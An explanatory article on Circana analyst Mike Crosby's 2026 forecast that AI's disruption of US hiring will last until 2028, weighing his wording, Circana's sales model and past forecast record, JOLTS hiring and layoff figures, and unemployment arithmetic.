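# Circana's forecast that AI's disruption of hiring will last until 2028

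## What Crosby forecast in August 2026

On August 9, 2026, Mike Crosby, an analyst at the American market research firm Circana, told executives of IT service companies that artificial intelligence (AI) would probably keep disrupting hiring through 2027 and that job growth could return by 2028. He also expected companies' adoption of AI to keep driving their spending on computer security. He spoke at XChange August 2026, a trade conference near Washington, D.C. The only known account of the talk is CRN's news report *AI’s Workforce Shock Is Unlikely To Ease In Near Term* (2026).

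The forecast concerns the effects of large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can write, reason and use software. Companies also run LLMs as AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using other software and either their own access rights or a person's. An agent that answers routine support requests does work that a company might otherwise have hired someone to do, and it also needs a login. Adopting agents could therefore slow hiring and raise security spending at the same time, which is roughly what Crosby predicted.

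### The speaker and the audience

Circana sells data on what people and companies buy. It took its name in 2023, after the NPD Group merged with IRI, two firms with roots in tracking consumer purchases. Crosby works on the technology side, and the *B2B Technology* page on Circana's website lists him as a senior industry advisor.

Crosby follows the reseller channel, the companies that buy technology from manufacturers and sell it to other businesses, often with services. Circana's Reseller Tracking Service gathers sales records from many of the largest technology resellers in the US, according to an awards announcement from the conference (Circana, 2026). Circana's *US B2B Technology Reseller Sales Grew 10% in 2022* (2023) described the sources as the top national solution providers and business e-commerce sites. Circana's *U.S. B2B Technology Revenue Grows 10% in First Half of 2026* (2026),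 published four days before the talk, reported that the channel took in $35.3 billion in that period, 10% more than a year earlier, with half of it from hardware. The release forecast 5% revenue growth for 2027 but did not mention AI's effect on hiring, which sales records of this kind do not measure.

Crosby's listeners ran managed service providers (MSPs), companies that look after other businesses' IT for a recurring fee. MSPs often charge per user or per device, so their revenue from a customer can stop growing when that customer stops adding staff. Crosby had made a similar point about software in an autumn 2025 interview, CRN's *Consultative AI Sales Will Drive Channel Growth Throughout 2026* (2025), saying that companies that hire fewer people need fewer seat licences, which are software licences charged per user. Slower hiring also affects hardware sellers. In an early 2026 interview,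 CRN's *Component Shortages Could Impact PC Refresh* (2026), he observed that most PCs bought for the 2025 upgrade cycle had replaced old machines instead of equipping new employees, so businesses bought fewer monitors and docking stations with them.

Crosby thought AI would also take over some of the work MSPs sell, starting with general, low-margin services such as the help desk. But slow hiring brings MSPs some business too. He was seeing larger companies turn to outside service providers for AI skills instead of recruiting their own specialists.

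The Channel Company owns CRN and runs XChange. It pays the airfare, hotel and meals of the attendees it accepts, according to the events listing *XChange August 2026* on GovEvents, and it presented that week's sales awards jointly with Circana. The only account of the talk was therefore published by the speaker's business partner, though none of this suggests that CRN misreported it.

### Quoted words and paraphrase

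The firmest wording in CRN's article is the reporter's and appears outside quotation marks. The reporter writes that the disruption to hiring is "unlikely to ease until 2028", calls it "probable" that it will remain a major factor through 2027, and writes that job growth "could return" by 2028, once businesses have adjusted to AI.

Crosby's own words are less definite. He said that by 2028 the industry would be "through a lot of this AI turnover and some of the staffing reductions" and would "start to show an inflection point on expansion and growth". "A lot of" leaves room for some turnover to continue after that. Business analysts use "inflection point" to mean a change of direction, and employment can turn upward while staying well below where it would have been without the disruption. "Turnover" could mean people leaving their jobs or the changeover to AI.

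The quotation doesn't include the year the reporter gives, but Crosby had given it himself in the early 2026 interview with CRN. He expected no return to job expansion "until probably 2028", a date he drew from Circana's modelling.

CRN's report of the talk gives no numerical probability, measure of jobs or month. "By 2028" could mean by January of that year or by some time before its end, which is a wide range for a forecast that reaches only about two years ahead. "The industry" is the reporter's phrase, and before an audience of MSPs it might well mean the IT industry. It more likely means the whole US economy, because Crosby's earlier remarks about 2028 concerned the national unemployment rate and the job prospects of college graduates in general.

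Crosby used the phrase "low-fire, low-hire" for present conditions. Economists more often say "low-hire, low-fire", meaning that employers take on few people and lay off few. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in the official survey of job openings and turnover, known as JOLTS, employers hired at a rate of 3.4% of employment in October 2026 and laid off or discharged 1%. In the same month, 2.1% of workers quit. In Marketplace's *What a "little changed" job market looks like from a recruiting perspective* (2026), recruiters called so little movement very unusual. In such a market, people who already have jobs are fairly safe, but people looking for a first job have trouble finding one.

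This fits Crosby's view of how AI was affecting work. In early 2026 he described companies using it for tasks that new employees would have done, so that a team of two could handle what had taken five. A company can shrink a team like that without a mass layoff by not replacing people who leave. He warned that firms that skip entry-level hiring will have nobody to promote some years later. He hoped that new kinds of jobs would appear, as they had after earlier technologies, but did not see them emerging yet.

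According to CRN's August report, hiring will recover in 2028 because businesses will have adjusted by then. The report doesn't explain why the adjustment should take about two years and not five. Theron McLarty, the founder of an advisory firm in Atlanta, told CRN that he doubted the 2028 date.

### Hardware, memory and security

Crosby said Circana expected unit sales of IT hardware to fall by about 5% in 2026 and another 3% in 2027, then start rising in 2028. The two declines would leave sales about 8% below their 2025 level before the recovery began.

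Revenue should hold up better than unit sales because prices are rising. Circana's website gives Crosby's more precise figures for 2026, with units down 4.8%, revenue up 8.5% and average selling prices up 13.9%. The figures are consistent, since the average selling price is revenue divided by units sold, and 0.952 × 1.139 is about 1.084. A reseller's revenue can therefore grow while its customers buy fewer machines. Unit sales are a better guide to hiring than revenue because they better reflect how many workers a business is equipping.

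Demand for AI infrastructure is one cause of the higher prices, and Crosby expected it to keep memory and storage expensive through 2028. Supply would begin to ease in 2029, and prices would fall later. Together, these forecasts imply that businesses will buy more hardware in 2028 while memory and storage are still expensive. Renewed hiring would help explain this, since new employees need computers, but CRN's report does not link hiring to hardware purchases.

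Crosby argued that companies need security to use AI safely, and that they increasingly treat spending on it as something they cannot cut. He named identity and access management (IAM), the systems that identify who or what is asking for access and control what it may do, as one of the fastest-growing kinds of software. His security forecast extended a trend already visible in Circana's sales data, which is easier than predicting a reversal, as he did for jobs.

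### Versions that can be checked

Nobody can score "job growth could return by 2028" as worded. Employment was still growing when Crosby said it, so "return" has to mean something stronger than growth above zero. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official jobs report for November, put the average gain over the previous twelve months at 67,000 jobs a month.

The table gives four versions with thresholds that Crosby did not supply. An occupation is exposed if AI could do or speed up a large share of its tasks.

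| Forecast | Position in late 2026 | Correct at the end of 2027 if | Correct at the end of 2028 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring stays slow, then recovers | Hires rate 3.4%, layoff rate 1% | The hires rate averages below 3.7% in the last three months of 2027, with layoffs still near 1% | The hires rate averages 3.7% or more in the last three months of 2028 |
| Payroll growth stays weak, then strengthens | 67,000 jobs a month | The 2027 average is below 100,000 a month | The 2028 average is above 100,000 a month |
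| Entry-level workers lose ground in exposed occupations, then stop losing it | Varies with the payroll study | Employment of under-25s in exposed occupations falls during 2027 relative to under-25s in other work | The gap stops widening during 2028 |
| AI keeps driving security spending | IAM among the fastest-growing kinds of software | Security software outgrows software as a whole in Circana's reseller data for 2027 | The same holds for 2028 |

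Other thresholds would also be reasonable. A hires rate of 3.7% is three tenths of a point above the October figure, too large a gap to come from rounding or small monthly changes. A gain of 100,000 jobs a month is about 50% more than the recent average. Averages are safer than single months because the Bureau of Labor Statistics can revise monthly estimates sharply. It first estimated that employers added 60,000 jobs in September 2026, then cut the figure to 3,000.

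The table includes the layoff rate because weak hiring can have more than one cause. If layoffs rose well above 1%, the market would no longer be low-fire, and an ordinary recession would become the more plausible explanation.

Hiring had begun to edge up by the autumn. The labour economist Guy Berger calculated that it was 1.7% higher in 2026 than in the second half of 2025, while layoffs were 2.3% lower. His *JOLTS Preview (October)* (2026) called this a very modest thaw. On a hires rate of 3.4%, a 1.7% rise is about 0.06 percentage points. At that pace the rate would take several years to reach 3.7%, so the increase does not yet count against Crosby's forecast.

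Crosby's forecast is firmer for 2027 than for 2028. He called continued disruption through 2027 "probable", so a strong recovery in hiring that year would be a clear miss. He used only "could" for 2028, so flat hiring that year would not strictly prove him wrong, though MSPs that had planned for growth in their customers' staff would probably still consider the forecast a miss.

### Timing and cause

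Crosby predicted how long the hiring slowdown will last and attributed it to AI, and either claim could be true without the other. Hiring might stay slow through 2027 and recover in 2028 because of interest rates or trade policy rather than AI. Or AI might keep closing off entry-level jobs while hiring picks up elsewhere.

Payroll growth is a poor test of whether AI is holding back hiring, because it depends on the supply of workers as well as the demand for them. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, noted that the labour force had shrunk by 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quoted, concluded that the economy cannot create many jobs when most people who want one already have one. He may go too far, since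 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted another 5.5 million people outside the labour force who wanted a job, and some of them may have stopped looking because so few employers were hiring. Still, if payrolls barely grow in 2027, a shortage of workers will be a serious alternative to AI as the explanation.

AI also creates jobs. Rainey credited heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, so in the payroll count, the factory jobs AI creates offset any office jobs it displaces.

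Crosby told CRN in early 2026 that AI had been "an easy answer" for companies explaining their layoffs, but that other factors were involved. In the autumn 2025 interview he traced part of the pressure to tariffs. Companies that could not pass the cost on to customers tried to save on staff, and AI let them do without entry-level workers. If he is right, hiring might recover when the cost pressure lifts, whether or not anybody has adjusted to AI.

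Job openings by industry bear more directly on whether AI is the cause, and the latest figures fit that explanation poorly. Openings rose by 214,000 in October 2026. Irwin pointed out that they rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both white-collar fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. Those two gains exceed the total net increase, so openings in the rest of the economy fell. However, openings don't always lead to hires, and one month is weak evidence of a trend.

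The best of the four tests of whether AI is the cause compares young workers in occupations exposed to AI with young workers in other occupations. A smaller labour force or a cautious central bank affects employers of every kind, whereas AI should most affect the work it can do. The comparison is imperfect because exposed occupations cluster in industries such as software and finance, which have their own booms and slumps. But if job prospects kept worsening for young accountants and programmers and not for young electricians and nurses, the difference would be hard to explain by tariffs and a shortage of workers.

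## Circana's model, the origin of the 2028 date and the record of past forecasts

Crosby drew the 2028 date from Circana's modelling, but Circana models technology sales. Its twice-yearly forecast, the Future of B2B Technology, covers unit sales, revenue and average selling prices for each kind of product. Unemployment matters to the forecast because it affects what businesses buy.

### How the forecast works

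Crosby described what goes into Circana's model in a 2023 interview, CRN's *B2B Forecast*. Circana starts with its point-of-sale history, which records what resellers sold and at what price. It adds macroeconomic indicators from a third party, and then Crosby and his colleagues apply their judgement. Crosby said in *B2B Technology Market Forecast to Grow 6% in 2025, Reports Circana* (2025) that the statistical part uses "advanced time series techniques".

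A time-series model finds regular patterns in past figures and extends them. A simple one for technology sales might look like this:

sales = trend + seasonal pattern + b × unemployment + c × inflation + error

The forecaster estimates b and c from earlier years. If sales had usually been 2% lower when unemployment was one percentage point higher, b would be about −2. Circana's descriptions contain no equation, and the real one is surely more complicated. But Crosby said in mid-2024, in CRN's *Momentum Growing In B2B Spending*, that Circana builds inflation, unemployment and other factors into its algorithm. Any model of that kind needs an unemployment figure for 2028 to forecast sales in 2028.

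The recovery in jobs was therefore probably an assumption behind the sales forecast rather than a result of it. The third party that supplies the indicators may also have supplied the unemployment forecast. Crosby's wording leaves some doubt, because he also told CRN in early 2026 that "some of the modeling" pointed to a slightly smaller workforce.

None of Circana's descriptions of its model lists AI adoption as an input. AI could still affect the forecast indirectly if it had already slowed sales, if the outside economists had allowed for it, or if Crosby and his colleagues had done so in their own adjustments. Past sales records would be little help in gauging AI's effect, since businesses had hardly begun to use AI agents when resellers made most of those sales.

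Circana has left a known risk out of a forecast before. In late 2024, when Donald Trump was about to take office and was proposing new tariffs, Crosby told CRN that Circana had not included them because they were speculative, though he also called them the biggest risk to the forecast (*2025 Channel Sales Outlook Looks Strong, Pending Tariff Decisions*, 2024). Leaving out a policy that may never happen is reasonable. The effect of future AI systems on hiring is at least as speculative, but a forecast that AI's disruption will ease in 2028 has to include some estimate of that effect.

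### From headcount to sales

An example with invented numbers shows how hiring affects technology sales. Suppose an MSP charges $150 a month for each of the 1,000 people its customers employ, which brings in $1.8 million a year. If the customers expand their staff by 3% a year, the MSP will have about 1,061 users after two years. If they don't expand, it will still have 1,000, and its annual fees will be about $110,000, or 6%, lower than with that growth. A software company selling seat licences at $30 a month each would lose about $22,000 a year in sales from the 61 missing users.

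Laptop sales react more strongly. Businesses replace PCs about every four years on average, according to Crosby, so these customers would buy 250 replacements a year. Growth of 3% adds another 30. When the growth stops, laptop sales fall from 280 to 250, or 11%, although nobody has lost a job.

But the timing of replacements affects sales even more. If the same customers kept their laptops for five years, they would buy 200 replacements a year instead of 250, a bigger drop than the one from the hiring freeze. In early 2026, Crosby thought businesses that use AI heavily might shorten the cycle to about three years, while others stretched it to five or six. A change in laptop sales could easily come from those decisions rather than from hiring.

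Sales also depend on how many people a company employs, not on how many it hires. A company that loses ten people and hires ten can give the old laptops and licences to the new staff, so it buys about as much as a company where nobody leaves or joins. A low-hire, low-fire labour market and a busy one can therefore look alike in Circana's data if total employment grows at the same rate, which is a serious limitation for a forecast about disruption to hiring.

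Work that companies give to outside specialists instead of new employees can offset the loss. In the example, new contracts worth $110,000 a year would make up for the missing user fees.

Circana's figures suggest that headcount has a fairly weak effect on software sales. In early 2026 Crosby expected software revenue to grow by about 4% that year, 6% in 2027 and 8% in 2028. He expected growth to speed up in 2027, largely because of demand for security, even though he expected few new jobs that year. His forecast for services was closer to the labour forecast. He expected services revenue to shrink by 2% in 2026, stay roughly flat in 2027 and grow by about 2% in 2028 as the economy picked up. In August 2026 Circana reported that combined revenue from software and services had risen by 8% in the first half of the year, despite the slow hiring.

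### Where 2028 came from

Crosby first mentioned 2028 early in his interview with CRN at the start of 2026, while describing the economic conditions behind the sales forecast and before any discussion of AI and jobs. He expected unemployment to peak at about 4.7%, perhaps go a little higher in 2027, and improve in 2028. He expected the economy to grow at about the same rate in 2026 and 2027 as in 2025. Faster growth in 2028, with inflation under control, "is what our algorithm is saying", he told CRN.

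He discussed tariffs, interest rates and new tax incentives for investment, all of which affect businesses whether or not they use AI. His remark about job expansion came much later, after the interviewer asked about layoffs that companies had blamed on AI. He added "that we were suggesting" to the date, apparently referring to the economic forecast he had already given. By August he was linking the same year to AI.

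Crosby had also pushed back the date of the general recovery. In the autumn of 2025 he told CRN that he expected tariffs to weigh less on business in 2027 and unit sales to improve a little that year. A few months later he expected unit sales to fall in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover in 2028. His reasons for caution in early 2026 included tariff costs that had not yet fully reached customers and a possible shortage of memory chips.

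A date based on AI would require estimates of how fast companies will adopt it, how much of new employees' work it can do and when it will create enough new jobs to compensate. Crosby gave none in either interview. In early 2026 he called AI's progress so far the tip of the iceberg and expected it to be "miles ahead of where we are now" in five years. That is hard to reconcile with businesses having largely adjusted by 2028. They might have adjusted to the AI of 2026 by then, but the AI of 2028 could do much more.

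The 2028 forecast looks mainly like a prediction of an ordinary economic recovery, to which Crosby later added an explanation about AI. AI could have somewhat influenced the date through the unemployment figures or the advisers' judgement, but Circana's model gives little reason to think that any effect AI has on hiring will fade in that year.

### The missing bench

Crosby's most developed argument about AI and jobs is that companies that skip entry-level hiring will later have a gap in their next tier of employees. He calls the junior employees a company can later promote its "bench". In the autumn of 2025 he told CRN that the gap would appear after about five years, the time a company normally needs to develop beginners for that tier. In early 2026 he shortened the estimate to two to four years.

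His argument implies that a shortage of people ready for promotion could continue after 2028, even if hiring recovers that year. Suppose a new employee needs three years to be ready for promotion, and a company hires no juniors in 2025, 2026 or 2027. The people it hired in 2024 will be ready in 2027, but nobody will become ready from 2028 to 2030. If it starts hiring juniors again in 2028, they will be ready in 2031. The shortage lasts as long as the hiring pause but starts later, by the length of the training. With two years of training it would run from 2027 to 2029, and with five years from 2030 to 2032.

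By Crosby's reasoning, companies would be short of experienced staff just when he expects most of the disruption to be over. The shortage might bring about the recovery if companies responded by hiring. But they would mostly want people with a few years' experience, and recruiting them from competitors would leave those competitors short. Pay for experienced workers would rise, while graduates looking for a first job might see little benefit until companies decided to train people again.

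Companies that foresaw the shortage would start hiring juniors before 2028. Others might never start, because a competitor can hire away the people they train. Neither response makes 2028 an especially likely year for the recovery.

The shortage could also be smaller than Crosby feared. If AI lets companies work with smaller teams, as he expected, they will need fewer people to promote. AI may also become able to do more of the work that people do after their first promotion.

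The argument was directly relevant to his audience. The leading IT service companies depend on entry-level staff for their profits, according to MSP Summit's *Top MSP News for Week of March 23* (2026), which summarised an annual pay survey by ConnectWise's Service Leadership. In that survey, 43.4% of IT solution providers had cut staff in 2025, up from 36.4% in 2024. The summary attributed the cuts to economic unease as well as automation, so the share due to AI is unknown.

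If Crosby is right about the bench, pay and vacancies for people with about three to five years' experience should start to rise relative to those for beginners in 2027 or 2028. That comparison would test the argument better than total employment would.

### Sales forecasts and outcomes

Circana and its predecessor NPD have published enough forecasts to compare with what happened. In the first forecast compared here, NPD (2021) expected revenue to fall by 2% in 2022 as demand returned to normal after the pandemic, but Circana later reported growth of 10%. NPD's dollar totals covered a wider market at the time, so the two figures may not be fully comparable.

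The next forecasts were about when the market would recover from a fall in 2023. Circana's *US B2B Technology Forecast Expects Unit Growth Through 2025* (2022) predicted 6% growth in 2024. Circana (2023) lowered that to 3% in July. Circana's *Three Years of Escalating Sales Growth Forecast in US B2B Technology* (2024) raised it to 7% in January and predicted that revenue would approach $80 billion in 2026.

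In August 2024 Circana forecast that sales would grow by 5% that year and by 8% in both 2025 and 2026. Circana's *Improving Economic Conditions and Anticipated PC Refresh to Drive B2B Technology Growth* (2024) shows that these figures cover all categories of sales. For computers alone, Crosby gave CRN forecasts of 7%, 12% and 6% for the same three years. He also said that total sales had been flat in the first half of 2024, so they would have had to grow by about 10% in the second half to reach 5% for the year. Sales slowed instead, and 2024 ended level with 2023 at $63 billion.

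The later forecasts were more accurate until 2026. Circana's *Annual Growth of 3% Forecast for B2B Technology Market* (2025) was slightly too low for 2025, when revenue grew by 4% to $65.8 billion. Circana's *B2B Technology Market Forecast to Grow 3% in 2026* (2026) came out in March, and the first half of the year was much stronger than it implied.

| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
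|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPD, December 2021 | −2% | +3% | – | – | – |
| Circana, December 2022 | – | −2% | +6% | +7% | – |
| Circana, July 2023 | – | −7% | +3% | – | – |
| Circana, January 2024 | – | – | +7% | over $70 billion | near $80 billion |
| Circana, August 2024 | – | – | +5% | +8% | +8% |
| Crosby, February 2025 | – | – | – | +6% | – |
| Circana, August 2025 | – | – | – | +3% | – |
| CRN, autumn 2025 | – | – | – | +4% to +5% | +4% to +5% |
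| Circana, March 2026 | – | – | – | – | +3% |
| **Outcome** | **+10%** | **−5% to −6%** | **0%** | **+4%** | **about +8%, partly forecast** |

The 2023 outcome is Crosby's estimate from the end of that year. The 2026 figure adds Circana's second-half forecast of $35.7 billion to first-half revenue of $35.3 billion. The total would be $71.0 billion, 7.9% more than in 2025.

Judged by the forecasts it published nearest the start of each year from 2023 to 2026 (−2%, +7%, +6% and +3%), Circana missed by an average of about 4.4 percentage points. A forecast of no growth every year would have missed by the same average. Four years are too few to show that the model adds nothing, but they give no sign that it does better than a very simple guess.

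Circana's forecasts erred in both directions, but they were too optimistic about the recovery. From December 2022 onwards, Circana consistently forecast growth for 2024, but growth did not return until 2025. Even a 2026 figure of $71.0 billion would be $6 billion below the August 2024 forecast of $77 billion.

### Hardware and memory prices

Most of the error for 2026 came from the price of hardware. Circana reported hardware revenue of $17.67 billion for the first half of the year, up 11%, so revenue in the first half of 2025 must have been about $15.9 billion. Hardware revenue for all of 2025 was $31.3 billion, which leaves about $15.4 billion for the second half. If second-half revenue grows by 8% in 2026, as Circana forecast in August, the total for 2026 will be about $34.3 billion, 9.5% more than in 2025.

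For revenue to rise by 9.5% while unit sales fall by about 5%, the average selling price would have to rise by about 15% (1.095 / 0.95 = 1.153), slightly more than the 13.9% on Circana's website.

In early 2026 Crosby expected hardware revenue to rise by 2% and units to fall by 4%, which implied a price increase of about 6%. His forecast for units was nearly the same as the later one, but the implied price increase was too low. If hardware had kept its 2025 prices, total revenue in 2026 would be about $66.5 billion, only 1% more than in 2025, so the apparent boom in business technology comes largely from higher prices per machine.

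Memory was the main surprise. CRN's *IT Distributors Warn Memory Shortages, Supply Chain Strains Impacting The Channel* (2026) cites HP's chief financial officer as saying that memory prices doubled in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter. Crosby warned in both January and March that manufacturers might not get enough memory and storage, but he underestimated how much the shortage would raise revenue.

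Price increases explain less of the growth at TD Synnex, a large distributor that supplies resellers. Its quarterly revenue grew by 31%. Kovar reported in *TD Synnex CEO Sees Growth Opportunity As Vendors Favor Global, End-To-End Distributors* (2026) that its chief executive, Patrick Zammit, attributed only three to four percentage points of that growth to higher average prices and early buying. However, TD Synnex also builds infrastructure for the largest data-centre operators, so its sales differ from those that Circana tracks. Zammit was also speaking in June, before another wave of price increases that he expected in July.

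Circana's forecast for the second half may already be too low. Distributors in the US and Canada took in a record $28.9 billion in the third quarter, 29.2% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Gibson (2026) in *Record revenue for North American IT distribution*. IDC's figures cover sales to resellers and include Canada, so they may not match Circana's. Todd (2026), in *AI infrastructure is no longer just a hyperscaler story*, linked the rise to demand for AI infrastructure, which companies can buy without hiring more office workers.

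Other forecasters broadly agreed with Crosby about the memory shortage but were less sure that it would last through 2028. In June 2026, IDC ruled out meaningful relief before the end of 2027 in *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026). Later that month, IDC (2026) expected the shortage to continue beyond 2027 in key parts of the market. According to PC Gamer's *Team Group CEO warns that DRAM and SSD prices will still rise*, the chief executive of Team Group, which makes memory modules, expected shortages until 2028. He also encouraged customers to buy soon, which is in his company's interest.

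The research firm TrendForce was more optimistic about NAND, the type of memory chip in solid-state drives. It expected supply to start growing faster than demand in 2027, which might ease the shortage in the second half of that year, according to Channel Insider's *Rising Memory and Storage Prices Challenge IT Partners*. Crosby did not expect relief on memory and storage until 2029. Supply can grow faster than demand for some time before a shortage ends, so the two forecasts are closer than their dates make them seem.

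IDC also forecast in June that worldwide PC shipments would fall by 11.3% in 2026. By December it expected a fall of about 14%, followed by another decline in 2027, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). These declines are larger than Circana's, but IDC's figures include consumer PCs and shipments in other countries, while Circana's covers all kinds of hardware sold through American resellers.

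Unit sales are a less reliable sign of hiring when prices are high, because businesses may put off buying laptops over price alone. Replacement cycles also affect unit sales. Businesses bought large numbers of PCs in 2020 and 2021 and began replacing them in late 2024 and 2025. On a four-year cycle, those newer PCs will be due for replacement in 2028 and 2029. A time-series model could therefore predict higher unit sales in 2028 even if it assumed no new jobs, so a recovery in unit sales that year would be weak evidence that hiring had recovered.

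### Crosby's earlier labour forecasts

Crosby had predicted a recovery in hiring before. At the end of 2023, in CRN's *Circana*, he said companies would hold back in 2024 and 2025 and hiring would probably start to pick up in 2026. He explained that companies usually wait for revenue and profits to improve before they hire. High interest rates and a slow economy were the problem then. He talked about AI mainly as a reason to buy new PCs and as a security tool.

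That forecast was right about the weak years and too optimistic about 2026, when hiring rose by less than 2%. In early 2026 he again predicted two weak years and a recovery in the third, although AI had by then become a large part of his explanation. Both times, he placed the recovery in the last year of the sales forecast he was presenting. Forecasters often assume that an economy will gradually return to normal, and that assumption could produce this pattern without any information about the particular year.

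His unemployment forecasts were also inaccurate. In late 2024 he told CRN that he expected a rate of about 4.1% in 2025, falling back to 4.0%, but unemployment had reached 4.5% by November 2025. He then expected a peak of about 4.7%, possibly followed by a further rise in 2027, but a year later the rate was down to 4.0%. The early 2026 sales forecast was therefore probably based on too high an unemployment figure, though his prediction of slow hiring that year held up well.

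The errors in the sales forecasts are a poor guide to how large an error to expect for jobs, because business technology revenue can rise or fall by 10% in a year and total employment almost never does outside a crisis such as the pandemic. The timing of recoveries is more comparable, because Crosby expected hiring and technology spending to improve in the same economic upturn. Sales growth returned a year later than he forecast. Between the end of 2023 and the start of 2026, he moved his date for a recovery in hiring from 2026 to 2028, so the expected recovery was no nearer.

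## Official job statistics and counts of announced layoffs

Crosby described the 2026 labour market more accurately than he had predicted its recovery. His phrase "low-fire, low-hire" fits the official figures from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). For this survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers each month how many posts they are trying to fill, how many people they hired and how many left. It sorts the departures, which it calls separations, into quits, layoffs and discharges, and a small remainder that includes retirements.

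### Hiring and layoffs since 2019

Employers hired 5.37 million people in October 2026, 100,000 fewer than in September, according to KSL's *Job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024*. That was 22% below the 6.86 million that YCharts' *US Hires* gives for February 2022. Monthly counts are noisy (they rose 13% between February and March 2026), so yearly averages are better for comparison. The hires rate averaged about 3.9% of employment in 2019 and 4.2% in 2022, according to DBnomics' *All areas*, a copy of the official series from early 2025. In October 2026 the rate was 3.4%. The US has nearly 160 million jobs, so returning to the 2019 rate would mean roughly 750,000 more hires every month.

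Layoffs were low too. Employers laid off or discharged 1.0% to 1.1% of their workers each month from April to August 2026, according to FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges*. The rate was 1.2% in January 2020, just before the pandemic, according to YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges Rate*.

The job market was less calm in 2025, when layoffs and discharges rose by 1.2 million, to 21.2 million, and hires fell by 1.5 million, to 63.0 million (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Quits fell by 1.3 million, nearly as much as hires. Fewer quits can reduce hiring even when no employer abolishes a post, because employers often replace workers who leave for other jobs, and those replacements may leave vacancies elsewhere. Weak hiring also reduces quits, because people stay put when they see few jobs to move to. Quits had hardly recovered by October 2026, when the rate was 2.1%. Hiring Lab's *November 2025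 JOLTS Report* (2026), from the research arm of the job site Indeed, had described a rate of 2.0% as below the 2019 average.

Low turnover also explains how employment could grow while hiring was so weak. Hiring Lab (2026) pointed out in June that employers hired at a rate of 3.2% in April 2026 and lost workers at a rate of 3.1%. That gap of a tenth of a percentage point equals about 160,000 jobs a month. Hiring Lab called this growth fragile because a small rise in quits or layoffs would erase it.

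Employers were advertising more jobs but filling fewer. Irwin put the job openings rate at 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024 but far below the peak of 7.5% in March 2022. The economist Carl Weinberg wrote in a commentary quoted by KSL that the fall in hires could mean weaker demand for workers or trouble finding qualified ones, and that "no one knows which".

The timing of the slowdown does not fit well with an explanation based on AI. In the DBnomics series, the national hires rate fell from 4.5% in February 2022 to 3.4% in July 2024, and it was still 3.4% more than two years later, despite the rapid spread of AI. All of the net decline came before companies were using AI agents on any scale. AI might still have prevented a recovery, but that is a weaker claim than saying AI caused the slump, and it is much harder to check.

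### The November jobs report

U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. Before these figures came out, ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) reported average growth of 86,000 jobs a month for the year so far. The new figures lower that average to about 71,000, still well above the 2025 average of 9,700.

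A single month of job losses doesn't mean much. Payrolls fell by 92,000 in February 2026 on the first estimate, largely because of strikes at the health care provider Kaiser Permanente, as iHireBroadcasting noted. Growth then resumed. The November losses were also mostly in jobs where LLMs can do little of the work. Rainey reported that leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000, while health care added 17,000.

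Analysts disagreed about the jobs report. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan thought conditions remained healthy, but Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck in a low-hire, low-fire situation. Others found the report confusing and hard to reconcile with other indicators, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

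The jobs report is hard to interpret partly because it combines two surveys. The payroll figure comes from a survey of employers, and the unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, which counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work and could start. People who stop looking are no longer counted in the labour force or the unemployment rate. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November, so the unemployment rate could fall to 4.0% even though payrolls also fell.

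### How weak hiring and low unemployment coexist

A simple formula connects hiring to unemployment. Suppose that each month a share s of employed people lose their jobs and a share f of unemployed people find one. Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal:

s × employed = f × unemployed

If u is the unemployment rate, dividing both sides by the labour force gives s(1 − u) = fu, and therefore

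u = s / (s + f)

| Monthly rate of job loss (s) | Monthly rate of job finding (f) | Unemployment rate (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 0.8% | 20% | 3.8% |

In the first row, an unemployed person takes four months on average to find work. If hiring slows so that it takes five, unemployment rises by about one percentage point. But if employers also let fewer people go, as in the last row, the rate returns to 3.8%. A low-hire, low-fire economy can therefore have the same unemployment rate as a lively one, although losing a job is less common and more serious in it. (The s in the formula isn't the JOLTS layoff rate, because some people who are laid off start another job at once and some who quit don't have one lined up.)

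A shrinking labour force can also hide the problem. At the rates in the second row, about 48 of every 1,000 people in the labour force are unemployed. If ten of those 48 stop looking for work, 38 of the remaining 990 are unemployed, and the unemployment rate is back to 3.8% although nobody has found a job.

Something similar may have happened over the year to November 2026, when the labour force shrank by about 1 million. An unemployment rate of 4.0% in a labour force of roughly 170 million means about 6.8 million people were unemployed. If that million were all still looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6%, slightly higher than a year earlier and close to the 4.7% peak that Crosby assumed in the sales forecast.

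That is an upper limit, because people who have retired or left the country are not looking for work, and the 4.0% rate correctly excludes them. By the same rough arithmetic, about 163 million people were in work in both Novembers, so people finding jobs seems to explain very little of the fall in unemployment from 4.5% to 4.0%. The payroll survey, however, recorded a gain of about 800,000 jobs over the year, and the gap between the two surveys is one reason to be careful with either.

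### Unemployment among young graduates

Suppose a class of graduates starts looking for work in June. If a quarter of those still searching find work each month, 18% will be without a job after six months, compared with 26% if a fifth do. This drop in the monthly job-finding rate, which adds one percentage point to the national unemployment rate, leaves nearly 50% more graduates still searching.

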